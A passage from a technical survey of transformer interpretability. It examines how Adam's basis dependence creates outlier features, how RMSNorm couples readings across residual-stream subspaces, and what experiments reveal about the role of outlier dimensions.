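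Later steps don't repair this. The squared gradient along the first new axis is

$$\frac{(g_1-g_2)^2}{2} = \frac{g_1^2+g_2^2}{2} - g_1g_2,$$

and Adam keeps no average of the product $g_1g_2$. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, prove that SGD is rotation-equivariant and that Adam is equivariant only when you reorder the coordinates. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, adds that flipping signs is harmless too.

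Adam treats all coordinate axes alike but differently from other directions, so it can explain why an outlier falls on a single coordinate but not why that coordinate is number 1415. Reordering the coordinates of the starting weights would move the outlier to a different coordinate.

Singh also shows the dependence in a transformer. He trained pairs of small models on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair initially computed the same function, but in one of them he had rotated each head's query and key matrices by the same random rotation, which leaves every attention score unchanged. Under Adam, the two models separated at the first step, by about ten thousand times as much as a pair that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, their products $W_Q^\top W_K$ were 56% apart. Under SGD, the pair stayed as close as rounding allowed. These rotations act inside a head's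 query-key space, not on the residual stream, and he did not measure outliers in this comparison.

None of this explains why large values gather on one coordinate. In the example, the step $(1, 1)$ is spread more evenly over the two weights than the gradient $(3, 1)$. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) break the change in kurtosis at each update into powers of the learning rate and find that most of the growth comes from higher-order terms. That fits their finding that lower learning rates produce smaller outliers, but there is still no full theory.

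### Training with other optimisers

The direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with SGD. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to store at low precision, cites such a comparison. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) climbed above 100 with Adam but stayed much lower throughout training with SGD.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a larger set of comparisons and built an optimiser, OrthoAdam, to isolate the effect. OrthoAdam multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix $Q$, computes Adam's averages and division in the rotated coordinates, and multiplies the resulting step by $Q^\top$ before applying it, so the model itself keeps its ordinary coordinates.

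They also changed softmax, to stop heads from having to place attention somewhere. Their softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{w_t}}{1+\sum_{t'} e^{w_{t'}}}.$$

The extra 1 acts like an additional token with a score of zero and nothing to copy. The table gives results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters.

| Optimiser | Normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
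| Adam | LayerNorm | Ordinary | 263.7 | 26.9 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, gain per coordinate | Softmax-1 | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single gain | Softmax-1 | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, single gain | Softmax-1 | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | RMSNorm, single gain | Softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | RMSNorm, single gain | Softmax-1 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
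| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | Softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single gain | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, gain per coordinate | Softmax-1 | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | Softmax-1 | 188.4 | 26.6 |

Kurtosis stayed high with RMSProp, which keeps Adam's division but doesn't average the gradient. It fell to 5.0 with SGD with momentum, which averages past gradients but doesn't divide. This suggests that the division causes the high kurtosis. Poor training doesn't explain the drop, since SGD with momentum reached the lowest perplexity in the table, although it needed eight times as many steps.

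Adam may not be the only cause of the outliers. In the last three rows, OrthoAdam removed them only when combined with both softmax-1 and a single gain. When each coordinate had its own gain, kurtosis was higher with OrthoAdam than with Adam in an otherwise identical model. These gains act on individual coordinates, so they break the symmetry of training even when the optimiser's averages don't. The Llama models have such gains, so changing the optimiser alone might not remove their outliers.

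Longer training runs, in which Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately, help to explain the role of softmax.

| GPT-2, 130 million parameters | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 |

Softmax-1 mainly reduced the extreme values on the first token, and OrthoAdam mainly reduced those on the other tokens. This matches the distinction between massive activations and outlier dimensions. But the effects did not separate this way in a Llama-2-style model of the same size. There, OrthoAdam with ordinary softmax left the figures for the first token and the other tokens almost unchanged (436 and 170). Only using both changes together lowered them, to 4.2 and 6.9.

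A model trained with OrthoAdam had a first-token kurtosis of 446, which is also hard to explain by symmetry. The first token's largest values fell on a few coordinates of the stream, even though the model had no per-coordinate gains and its optimiser kept its averages in random coordinates. Something else in its training must have favoured those few coordinates, but the experiments don't identify it.

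### Optimisers that choose their own rotation

OrthoAdam uses a random rotation, but other optimisers calculate one from the gradients, chiefly to speed up training. SOAP, for example, finds the main directions of a weight matrix's recent gradients, runs Adam along them and rotates the result back. Such optimisers are called non-diagonal because they can combine the gradients of different weights instead of rescaling each one separately.

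He and colleagues compared SOAP with AdamW, the common variant of Adam, in a Pre-Norm model with 125 million parameters. They took the root mean square of each coordinate over many tokens, then computed the uncentred kurtosis of those values. This measure equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large, so the results are not comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues. The kurtosis was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP, and the SOAP model also had lower perplexity, 14.80 against 15.40. SOAP achieved this with LayerNorm and its usual gains, the setting in which OrthoAdam had failed. A rotation fitted to the gradients may work better than a random one, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

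Normalisation also matters. He et al. designed a transformer block that drops the standard normalisation layers, scales down its output, and normalises queries and keys. At 7 billion parameters, still with AdamW, the model using this block had a peak kurtosis under 10, while the Pre-Norm model exceeded 600 at a similar loss. He et al. attribute extreme outliers to the combination of Pre-Norm and per-coordinate adaptation.

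An identity from the same study separates the existence of a large component from its position. Let $X$ hold the vectors of $n$ tokens as rows $x_\alpha$, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\,\text{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}\left(X^\top X\right)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\left(x_\alpha^\top x_\beta\right)^2.$$

The right-hand side depends only on how similar the tokens' vectors are, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. The left-hand side splits this total between kurtosis and correlations among coordinates, so a rotation can only shift it from one term to the other. The total is large when the vectors are very similar. In a Pre-Norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the same layer where the average similarity between token vectors peaked above 0.8. A full explanation therefore needs to cover both why tokens come to share a large component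 and why that component lies along a coordinate axis. Adam's dependence on the basis is most directly relevant to the second question.

The largest test so far used Muon, an optimiser that updates a weight matrix by roughly equal amounts along all its singular directions. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) reports a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, whose excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models. The model also used a single-gain RMSNorm and an extra learned projection for the embeddings, so this comparison doesn't show how much Muon contributed.

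Muon is already used well beyond that scale. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, was trained with a variant of Muon. It also notes that developers usually train embeddings and biases with Adam, which could reintroduce a preference for single coordinates.

### Does training need the preferred coordinates?

Adam's dependence on the basis helps it train quickly. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates. A rotation that mixed all the model's weights slowed training by 16% for GPT-2 and by 96% for a small image transformer. Xie and colleagues found that Adam did worse at training GPT-2 in rotated coordinates than a version of SGD with one adaptive step size for all the weights.

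These results can be reconciled with those of Elhage and colleagues, who trained models with rotations and saw no loss in performance. Rotating all the weights mixes weights from different layers, which have little to do with each other, but rotating the residual stream does not. When Maes and colleagues mixed only the weights that feed into the same output neuron, Adam performed as well as before, and slightly better in GPT-2. Rotating to the main directions of each layer's gradient matrix made training faster. OrthoAdam's perplexity was also close to Adam's. Adam evidently benefits from separate step sizes, but it can also use them in coordinates other than the residual stream's numbered ones.

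### A trained model can still be rotated

"Broken rotation invariance" thus describes training and the activations it produces. If you rotate the starting weights and train with Adam, you get a different model. Statistics such as kurtosis, or a count of coordinates above 6, also change with the basis. The function that the finished model computes does not depend on the basis, because its matrices can be changed to compensate for a rotation after training just as they can before.

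*QuaRot* (2024) rotates a finished model to spread its outliers over many coordinates. The rotation itself leaves the output unchanged, but it makes 4-bit storage more accurate. It also keeps all the content of those coordinates, so *QuaRot*'s success doesn't show that the model can do without that content. *S2D* calls the extreme magnitudes artefacts of optimisation "rather than functionally necessary features". That is reasonable for training in general, since models without outliers can perform just as well. But deleting them from a model that has already learned to use them can damage it, as it did with BERT and Llama-2.

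The rotation doesn't help a subspace account either. It spreads the large component over many coordinates but leaves its length and its angles to everything else unchanged, along with the normalisation factor, the queries and keys, and the attention weights. Different training can also shrink the component itself. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model of Kaul and colleagues, the largest value on tokens after the first averaged 7,051 across layers with Adam and ordinary softmax, and 132 with OrthoAdam and softmax-1. Spreading 7,051 at random over 2,000 coordinates, roughly the width of a model this size, would leave typical values near 160 and a largest value of around 500. The large component must therefore have been much smaller in the second model, not just rotated.

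## How does normalisation let one subspace change what is read from another?

In a Pre-Norm transformer, the normalisation factor depends on the whole residual vector, so content that an attention head's matrices discard can still change the size of what they keep.

### How outside content enters a reading

Let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace a head reads. Split the residual vector into $x = x_{\text{in}} + x_{\text{out}}$, where $Px_{\text{in}} = x_{\text{in}}$ and $Px_{\text{out}} = 0$. Without normalisation, the head receives $Px = x_{\text{in}}$, so $x_{\text{out}}$ has no effect.

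RMSNorm divides $x$ by $|x|/\sqrt{d}$, where $|x|$ is the length of the vector and $d$ is its number of coordinates. The head then gets

$$P\,\frac{\sqrt{d}\,x}{|x|} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,x_{\text{in}}}{|x_{\text{in}} + x_{\text{out}}|}.$$

Menary and colleagues derive the same result, apart from the constant $\sqrt{d}$. Because the numerator contains only what the head reads while the denominator depends on everything in the stream, content outside the subspace can make a reading stronger or weaker but can't change its direction within the subspace.

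RMSNorm's learned gains don't remove this dependence, because RMSNorm computes $|x|$ before it applies them. A gain of zero on an outlier coordinate would hide that coordinate from every head in the block, but the coordinate would still count towards the length and so weaken every reading.

The formula for RMSNorm is also a good guide to LayerNorm, because LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes little from the residual vector. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B. They found that, on average, residual vectors have almost no component along the all-ones direction, which is the component that mean subtraction removes.

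The same measurements show that residual vectors grow longer with depth and that their lengths vary widely between tokens. Normalisation passes this variation on to the readings. It reduced the standard deviation of the lengths by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the model. But these figures don't show how much the lengths vary among ordinary tokens, because they cover all tokens, and a few first tokens with massive activations could account for much of the spread.

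### An example with one outlier coordinate

Suppose a residual vector has 4,096 coordinates and that all of them except one have a combined length of 64, as they would if their values were around 1. A head reads a value of 5 along some direction that doesn't involve the remaining coordinate. If that coordinate has the value $c$, the reading after RMSNorm is

$$5 \times \frac{64}{\sqrt{64^2 + c^2}}.$$

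| Value of the outlier coordinate | Length of the vector | Normalisation factor | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 67.1 | 1.05 | 4.77 |
| 60 | 87.7 | 1.37 | 3.65 |
| 1,000 | 1,002.0 | 15.66 | 0.32 |

When a coordinate the head doesn't read rises from 20 to 60, the reading weakens by 24%. If that coordinate is 1,000, which is modest for a massive activation, about 6% of the reading remains.

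These numbers don't depend on the large value lying on a single coordinate, because a rotation leaves $|x|$ unchanged. A rotation could spread the value of 1,000 evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, adding less than 16 to each. The vector would then have no extreme coordinate, but the head, with its matrices rotated to match, would still read 0.32.

The effect does not require an outlier. The reading would also fall from 4.77 to 3.65 if the outlier stayed at 20 and the ordinary content outside the subspace grew by about a third. The coupling depends on the magnitude of the outside content, whether or not that content is aligned with a coordinate axis.

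### What exact independence requires

Without normalisation, a matrix can read two subspaces separately as long as they are linearly independent, even if they aren't at right angles. For example, if two directions are 60 degrees apart, a suitable matrix can extract the value along one without any contribution from the other.

Pre-Norm adds a requirement when one head reads subspace A and another reads subspace B. The length of $x$ must not depend on the content of either subspace, or a change in one would alter what the head reading the other receives. If the two contents can vary freely, $|x|$ must therefore be the same for every combination.

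Menary and colleagues' main theorem is that Pre-Norm allows independent reading only if the subspaces are mutually orthogonal spheres. A sphere here means that the part of $x$ in that subspace always has the same length, whatever it encodes. In a one-dimensional subspace, this leaves only two possible values, such as 3 and −3. If the parts are also at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$|x|^2 = |x_A|^2 + |x_B|^2 + \dots,$$

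and the sum is constant because every term is constant.

The 60-degree case shows why the right angles matter. Let $x_A$ have length 3 and let $x_B$ be 3 or −3 times a unit vector at 60 degrees to it. Both parts have constant length, but $|x|^2$ is 27 when the sign is positive and 9 when it is negative. The first head's reading, before the factor $\sqrt{d}$, is 0.58 in the positive case and 1 in the negative case. At right angles, it would be 0.71 in both cases.

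Fixing lengths also uses up capacity. A five-dimensional stream can hold an ordinary sphere (three dimensions) and a circle (two) in orthogonal subspaces, but not two ordinary spheres, which would need six dimensions.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Its proof assumes that each term in $|x|^2$ must be constant separately, but a component can vary in a way that offsets the others. Suppose that two heads read coordinates $a$ and $b$, each of which can take any value between −3 and 3, and that a third coordinate, which neither head reads, equals

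$$\sqrt{25 - a^2 - b^2}.$$

The vector's length is always 5, so each head's reading depends only on its own coordinate, even though neither $a$ nor $b$ has a constant magnitude. This example satisfies the proof's starting assumptions, which allow components that depend on several concepts. Independent reading requires only a constant $|x|$, and orthogonal spheres are one way to provide it. Menary and colleagues measure the lengths of whole vectors, so their experiments are relevant to this weaker condition but don't test for spheres.

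The theorem also has a counterpart for QKV-Norm, a design that normalises each query, key and value after the head's matrices have produced it.

| Design | What the model normalises | Condition for independent reading, according to Menary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | Nothing | Linearly independent subspaces |
| Pre-Norm | The whole residual vector | Mutually orthogonal spheres |
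| QKV-Norm | Each query, key and value | Linearly independent subspaces |

### A large constant coordinate reduces interference

Outliers can make it easier to read subspaces independently when their large values don't change, even though they appear harmful in the worked example. This follows from the formula rather than from an experiment.

Let $c$ be the value of the large coordinate and $r$ the combined length of everything else, so $|x|^2 = r^2 + c^2$. For small changes,

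$$\frac{\Delta|x|}{|x|} \approx \frac{r^2}{r^2+c^2}\cdot\frac{\Delta r}{r} \;+\; \frac{c^2}{r^2+c^2}\cdot\frac{\Delta c}{c}.$$

The two weights add up to one. As $c$ grows, the normalisation factor depends more on the large coordinate and less on everything else.

If content outside the head's subspace grows until $r$ is 10% larger than the earlier vector's value of 64, the head's reading falls by 9.1% with no outlier, 5.2% with a constant outlier of 60, and only 0.04% with a constant outlier of 1,000. With the largest outlier, the other subspaces hardly affect one another through normalisation, even if they aren't spheres or at right angles.

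All the readings shrink from 5 to 0.32. But the reduction is nearly the same every time, so training can compensate by making the gains or the head's matrices about 16 times larger. Training can't compensate this way when the outlier varies unpredictably between 20 and 60.

This protection depends on the large value staying nearly constant. When $c$ dominates the vector, a 5% change in $c$ changes every reading by about 5%. Sun and colleagues found that the standard deviation of Llama-2-7B's largest massive activation was 5.5% of its average. Readings from that token could therefore vary by about 5% for this reason alone, even though the token's other content would barely affect them.

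An outlier dimension with the same large value on every token would protect readings at every token from changes in other subspaces. A massive activation protects only readings at its own token, and it makes that token's normalisation factor very different from those of its neighbours.

### Separate effects on queries, keys and values

An attention head uses normalised vectors in several places, and a change in scale has a different result in each. Write $n_x$ for the normalisation factor of the receiving token and $n_t$ for that of source token $t$. If $w^*_t$ is the score without normalisation and $m^*_t = W_{OV}y_t$ is the message the head would copy, then Pre-Norm gives

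$$w_t = \frac{w^*_t}{n_x\,n_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{m^*_t}{n_t}.$$

The receiving token's factor divides every score by the same amount, so a change in the query's scale makes attention sharper or flatter but never changes the order of the tokens. Suppose an outlier in the receiving token has the value 20 and the only two source tokens have scores of 6 and 4. The higher-scoring token gets 88% of the attention. If the outlier rises to 60, the scores drop to 4.59 and 3.06, and that token's share falls to 82%. At 1,000, the scores are 0.40 and 0.27, and the share is 53%.

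A source token's factor affects only that token's score, so it can change the order. Suppose that the receiving token stays the same and the outlier rises from 20 to 60 in the source token with the score of 6. Its score drops to 4.59 while its competitor stays at 4, and its share falls to 64%. Above about 78 it falls behind, and at 1,000 it gets 3%. Negative scores move the other way. A token with a score of −4 gains attention when its key shrinks, because its score rises towards zero. (Tokens also compete in softmax without any normalisation, so a head's output can change even when every individual reading stays the same.)

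The message shrinks in proportion to the scale of the value. In an ordinary Pre-Norm block, keys and values come from the same normalised vector, so an outlier in a source token affects both. When the outlier in the example rises to 60, the token gets less attention and its message is 24% weaker. Together, the two effects reduce its contribution to the receiving token by 44%.

The effect of a small change in attention scores depends on how concentrated the attention is. If a token has attention share $a$, that share changes at a rate of $a(1-a)$ with respect to the token's score. The rate is 0.25 at a share of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token therefore hardly responds to small changes in queries and keys, but it passes on almost all of any change in that token's value vector.

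### Circuit collapse

Concentrated attention can fail abruptly when a change in scale is large enough to give a different token the highest attention score. Menary and colleagues call this circuit collapse. In the induction circuit, for example, the head that should attend to the previous token would attend to another token, and the next head would receive the wrong information.

They derive when this happens. Let $t^*$ be the token that the head originally selects and $t$ a competitor, both with positive scores. If small fractional changes $\kappa$ affect the lengths of the query and the two keys, the competitor takes over when

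$$\frac{w_{t^*}}{w_t} < \frac{1 + \kappa^q + \kappa^k_t}{1 + \kappa^q + \kappa^k_{t^*}}.$$

If only the query changes, the right-hand side equals 1 and the order stays the same. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would concentrate the attention further, but it wouldn't help, because the ratio on the left would stay the same. Only the relative difference between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 100 give the first token 88% of the attention, just as 6 and 4 do, but with 102 and 100, shortening the first token's key by 2% is enough to remove its lead.

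The angle between keys has a similar effect. Suppose that all keys have the same length and the query points exactly along the selected one. A key 10 degrees away gets a higher attention score if it becomes about 1.5% longer than the selected key. At 30 degrees, it must become about 15% longer. Heads that distinguish between similar keys are therefore the most vulnerable to changes in relative key length.

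### The addition experiments

Menary and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers they had trained to do sums such as 453 + 16 + 17 − (−846), one character at a time. Their main model had ten layers, a 512-dimensional residual stream and 12 heads per layer.

They first measured how much the vectors' lengths varied. For each head, they compared the lengths with the head's median, giving more weight to tokens that received more attention. In the main Pre-Norm model, 90% of the weighted distribution lay within 20% of the median. Across this model and two variants, the range was roughly 30%. The lengths varied more in a model with QKV-Norm, where independent reading doesn't depend on them, although the difference was smaller in one variant.

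These figures exclude the beginning-of-sequence token, which often lay apart from the others and would have inflated the spread. Tokens of this kind are the most likely to have massive activations in large language models. In the Pre-Norm addition model, the token still tended to lie fairly close to the others, so the experiment provides little evidence about vectors whose lengths differ by a factor of ten or more.

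Menary and colleagues then added noise by multiplying the lengths of queries, keys and messages by random factors. With 1% noise in all layers, the main model's accuracy per character fell by about 10%, and a variant's fell by about 20%. When they added noise only to the queries and keys of heads that gave at least 95% of their attention to one token, the model tolerated noise of a few per cent. Most of the drop in accuracy came from heads with less concentrated attention.

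This agrees with the theory, but Menary and colleagues point out that the reason could also be that heads with spread-out attention are more common or more important to this model. Errors also build up from layer to layer, which may partly explain why so little noise does so much damage.

The circuit collapse experiment added noise to each layer separately, so errors in earlier layers had no effect. In the main model, 1% of concentrated attention patterns switched to a different token at a noise level of 11%. The two variants reached the same rate at 7.5% and 5.5%. If the new pattern also had to put at least 95% of its attention on one token, the main model reached the 1% rate at 17% noise.

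The lengths naturally vary by a similar amount. 90% of them are within 20% of the median, which implies a standard deviation of about 12% if they are normally distributed. The model learned its task with this variation present, so it doesn't follow that 1% of attention patterns fail in normal use.

Menary and colleagues also used noise that varied queries, keys and messages independently, whereas real interference would affect a token's keys and values together, in every head of the block. They measured how much damage such interference could do, but did not observe one real subspace interfering with another.

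### A fixed normalisation factor in GPT-2

A more direct test is to hold the factor constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced each token's standard deviation with a fixed average in all four sizes of GPT-2. Doing this everywhere at once broke the models beyond repair, so they changed one normalisation step at a time and continued training in between.

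The final models were only slightly worse than the originals. Their loss on a filtered version of the Pile was 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than that of the best comparison model. The largest model, GPT-2 XL, failed badly on a few sequences from the unfiltered Pile, which raised its average loss to 130 but hardly changed its median loss. The results suggest that models of this size can predict text well without a normalisation factor that varies from token to token. But the original models do depend on it, since they needed further training to work without it.

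That training also changed the residual stream. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector was nearly ten times as long as other tokens' vectors, and its length rose from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. In the model with fixed factors, the first token's vector length stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout. Baroni and colleagues had added a penalty for uneven lengths, but they saw the same change without it.

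Baroni and colleagues also measured the error caused by ignoring changes in the normalisation factor. Direct logit attribution, a common way to estimate a head's direct contribution to the model's predictions, holds the final normalisation factor at the value it had when the model ran. They compared these estimates with the effect of removing each head's output and recomputing the factor. In GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. In the model with fixed factors, it was zero.

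Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another. On 480 IOI prompts, it was no more accurate in the model with fixed normalisation factors, so its errors probably come from other nonlinear steps. Dependence on the factor is not always accidental, since GPT-2 Medium has neurons whose effect on the loss disappears once the factor is fixed.

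### Normalising after the head's matrices

QKV-Norm deals with the problem by normalising after the projection instead of before it. The head computes $q = W_Q x$ from the unnormalised stream, then divides $q$ by a multiple of its own length. If $W_Q$ extracts only $x_{\text{in}}$, then $x_{\text{out}}$ has no effect on the result.

With QKV-Norm, signals that the same head reads can still interfere with each other. Suppose a query consists of two numbers, the first of which is 3. If the second rises from 0 to 4, the query's length rises from 3 to 5, so the normalised value of the first number falls from 1 to 0.6. QKV-Norm also discards the query's length, so $(3, 4)$ and $(0.3, 0.4)$ become identical.

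A related design, QK-Norm, normalises only queries and keys, and models can use it together with Pre-Norm. Dividing a query or key by its own length cancels any factor that multiplied the whole vector, so content outside the subspace no longer affects the attention scores through RMSNorm, apart from a tiny effect of the constant $\epsilon$. That content still affects the size of the values, because QK-Norm doesn't normalise them.

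This protection depends on each head having its own denominator. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) compares that arrangement with one in which all the heads in a layer share a denominator computed from all their queries. With a shared denominator, a head's query shrinks when the other heads' queries grow. In a layer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions, where all queries start with the same length, each has a length of about 11.3 after normalisation. If 31 of the queries double in length before normalisation, the normalised length of the remaining one falls to about 5.7 and that head's attention becomes flatter.

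More independent reading did not lead to better generalisation in the addition experiments. Menary and colleagues trained their main models on sums with three, four or six numbers.

| Numbers in each sum | Accuracy per character, Pre-Norm | Accuracy per character, QKV-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 or 6 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 66.7% | 46.8% |

The QKV-Norm model also concentrated its attention on single tokens much less often. It may have learned a different method for the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interference.

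QKV-Norm has done slightly better than Pre-Norm in language models. *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for models with 550 million parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity on web text from C4 was 20.30 with Pre-Norm, 20.22 with QK-Norm added, and 19.96 with QKV-Norm in the attention blocks. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short passages, was 52.0%, 52.3% and 52.6% respectively.

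Zhuo and colleagues attribute the benefit to training stability. In their analysis of Pre-Norm, the bound on the gradient of $W_Q$ grows with the size of the head's other three matrices, while with QKV-Norm it grows only with the size of $W_O$. Their results show that a language model can omit Pre-Norm from its attention blocks without losing performance. They did not test whether heads read their subspaces more independently, so the results don't show that reduced interference caused the improvement.

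## What do outlier dimensions do for the model?

Deleting a few outlier dimensions damages most trained models far more than deleting random coordinates does, so they are not simply noise. But in a model with normalisation, deleting a coordinate can both remove any information it held and rescale the rest of that token's vector. Some researchers therefore argue that outlier dimensions exist to control scale, and others that they carry content, such as how common a word is.

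### Early deletion experiments

Kovaleva and colleagues found that deleting two outlier dimensions nearly doubled BERT-base's loss, and the effect was larger in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Zeroing the LayerNorm gains and biases of two outlier coordinates in every layer of RoBERTa raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while doing the same to random pairs raised it to 2.00.

They also fine-tuned BERT-base (trained it further) on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and then deleted each outlier dimension separately. Deleting dimension 308 lowered the score by 23.4 points on a test of sentence similarity but by only 2.2 on a test of grammaticality. For dimension 381, the losses were 4.4 and 22.2 points. This suggests the two dimensions hold different content. However, 308 is large in most layers and 381 mainly in layers 7 to 10, so deleting them also changes the scale at different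 depths.

Deleting the outlier dimensions in the last layer alone had little effect, but the loss grew as the deletion covered more of the earlier layers. Much of the harm therefore arises when later layers process the altered vectors. A model can also learn to work without these coordinates. When Kovaleva and colleagues deleted both before fine-tuning, BERT lost at most 2.9 points on any task, compared with up to 44.1 when they deleted them afterwards.

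### The rescaling hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues propose that an outlier dimension works with RMSNorm to shrink the rest of the vector, an effect they call outlier-driven rescaling. They explain attention sinks similarly, with softmax in place of RMSNorm.

Their main clue is the size of the learned RMSNorm gains. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 was large for all tokens. Most gains were close to 1, but the gain for this coordinate differed from 1 in every layer and was as low as 0.004. In other models, they found gains of about 0.006 at such coordinates. A gain of 0.004 reduces a coordinate that is 250 times the typical size to the typical size. The coordinate still has its full effect on the normalisation factor, but after the gain is applied it contributes little to the heads' input.

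Qiu and colleagues derive a limit on the size of the normalised vector. Let $r$ be the outlier coordinate's magnitude divided by the length of the whole vector, and let $g_{\max}$ be the largest gain. If the outlier's gain is at most $\varepsilon g_{\max}$, then

$$\lVert \text{RMSNorm}(x)\rVert_{\text{rms}} \le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\varepsilon^2 r^2},$$

where the left-hand side is the root mean square of the output. The outlier accounts for a share $r^2$ of the squared length, and its small gain almost eliminates that share. The other coordinates account for the remaining $1-r^2$, with gains of at most $g_{\max}$.

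With $\varepsilon = 0.006$, the limit is 87% of $g_{\max}$ when $r$ is 0.5, 44% when $r$ is 0.9, and 14% when $r$ is 0.99. A falling limit alone doesn't prove that the output shrinks, but the output reaches the limit when all the other gains are equal and the outlier's gain is exactly $\varepsilon$ times theirs. Most of the gains that Qiu and colleagues measured were close to that case.

The bound doesn't explain why the model needs an outlier. If the outlier shrank every token's vector by the same amount, the model could get the same result with smaller gains instead. One possible reason is that a large constant outlier keeps the normalisation factor almost fixed, and so preserves differences in the length of the other content that RMSNorm would otherwise erase. Qiu and colleagues don't test whether models use these differences, and they list why models need rescaling as an open question.

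### Clipping large values during training

To test whether models need their outliers, Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens and capped the values in the residual stream. With a cap of 100, a value of 2,000 becomes 100. They repeated some tests with gated attention, which lets the model scale a head's output directly and greatly reduces massive activations and attention sinks.

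| Attention | Change to the model | Largest value | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary | Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Ordinary | Clipping at 100 or at 10 | – | Training diverged |
| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated | Clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

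With ordinary attention, clipping at 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes during training and raised the final loss by 0.006, which increases perplexity by about 0.6%. Clipping at 100 or below made training fail. These results are weak evidence about outlier dimensions in particular, because the limit applies to massive activations too.

The models with gated attention offer a better test because most of their remaining outliers are outlier dimensions. Even with clipping at 10, training finished and the loss rose by only 0.003. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the instability came mainly from disrupting attention and that outlier dimensions make a smaller contribution of their own. The evidence for that contribution is weak, because they report one loss per setting and don't estimate how much it varies between training runs.

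Qiu and colleagues also limited large values indirectly. Most current models use a function called SwiGLU in their feed-forward blocks, and it can produce very large outputs. Replacing part of it with a bounded function reduced the largest value from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. They attribute the higher loss to the removal of outlier-driven rescaling. But when both models used gated attention, the bounded version had a slightly lower loss than SwiGLU (1.955 against 1.957), even without a substitute for the outlier dimensions. This again suggests that the main difficulty was in attention.

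### PreAffine and GatedNorm

If a model needs the rescaling but not the large values, its outliers should shrink when it has another way to rescale. Qiu and colleagues tested two additions to RMSNorm.

PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned number $a_j$ before normalisation:

$$\text{PreAffine}(x) = \text{RMSNorm}(a \odot x),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The model can then keep a moderate value in the residual stream and enlarge it only when RMSNorm computes the factor. In one model, the multiplier for coordinate 1326 was 7.19, so a value of 20 had the same effect on the factor as a value of 144. The ordinary gain at that coordinate was 0.06, which reduced its direct contribution afterwards.

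PreAffine therefore moves the outlier from the activations into the weights. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, large values surged during the first 10% of training and then declined, possibly because the multipliers needed time to grow. Someone who searches such a model's residual stream for large values could overlook a coordinate that still strongly influences every reading.

GatedNorm adds a step after normalisation. If $y = \text{RMSNorm}(x)$, the model computes

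$$y' = y \odot \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\right).$$

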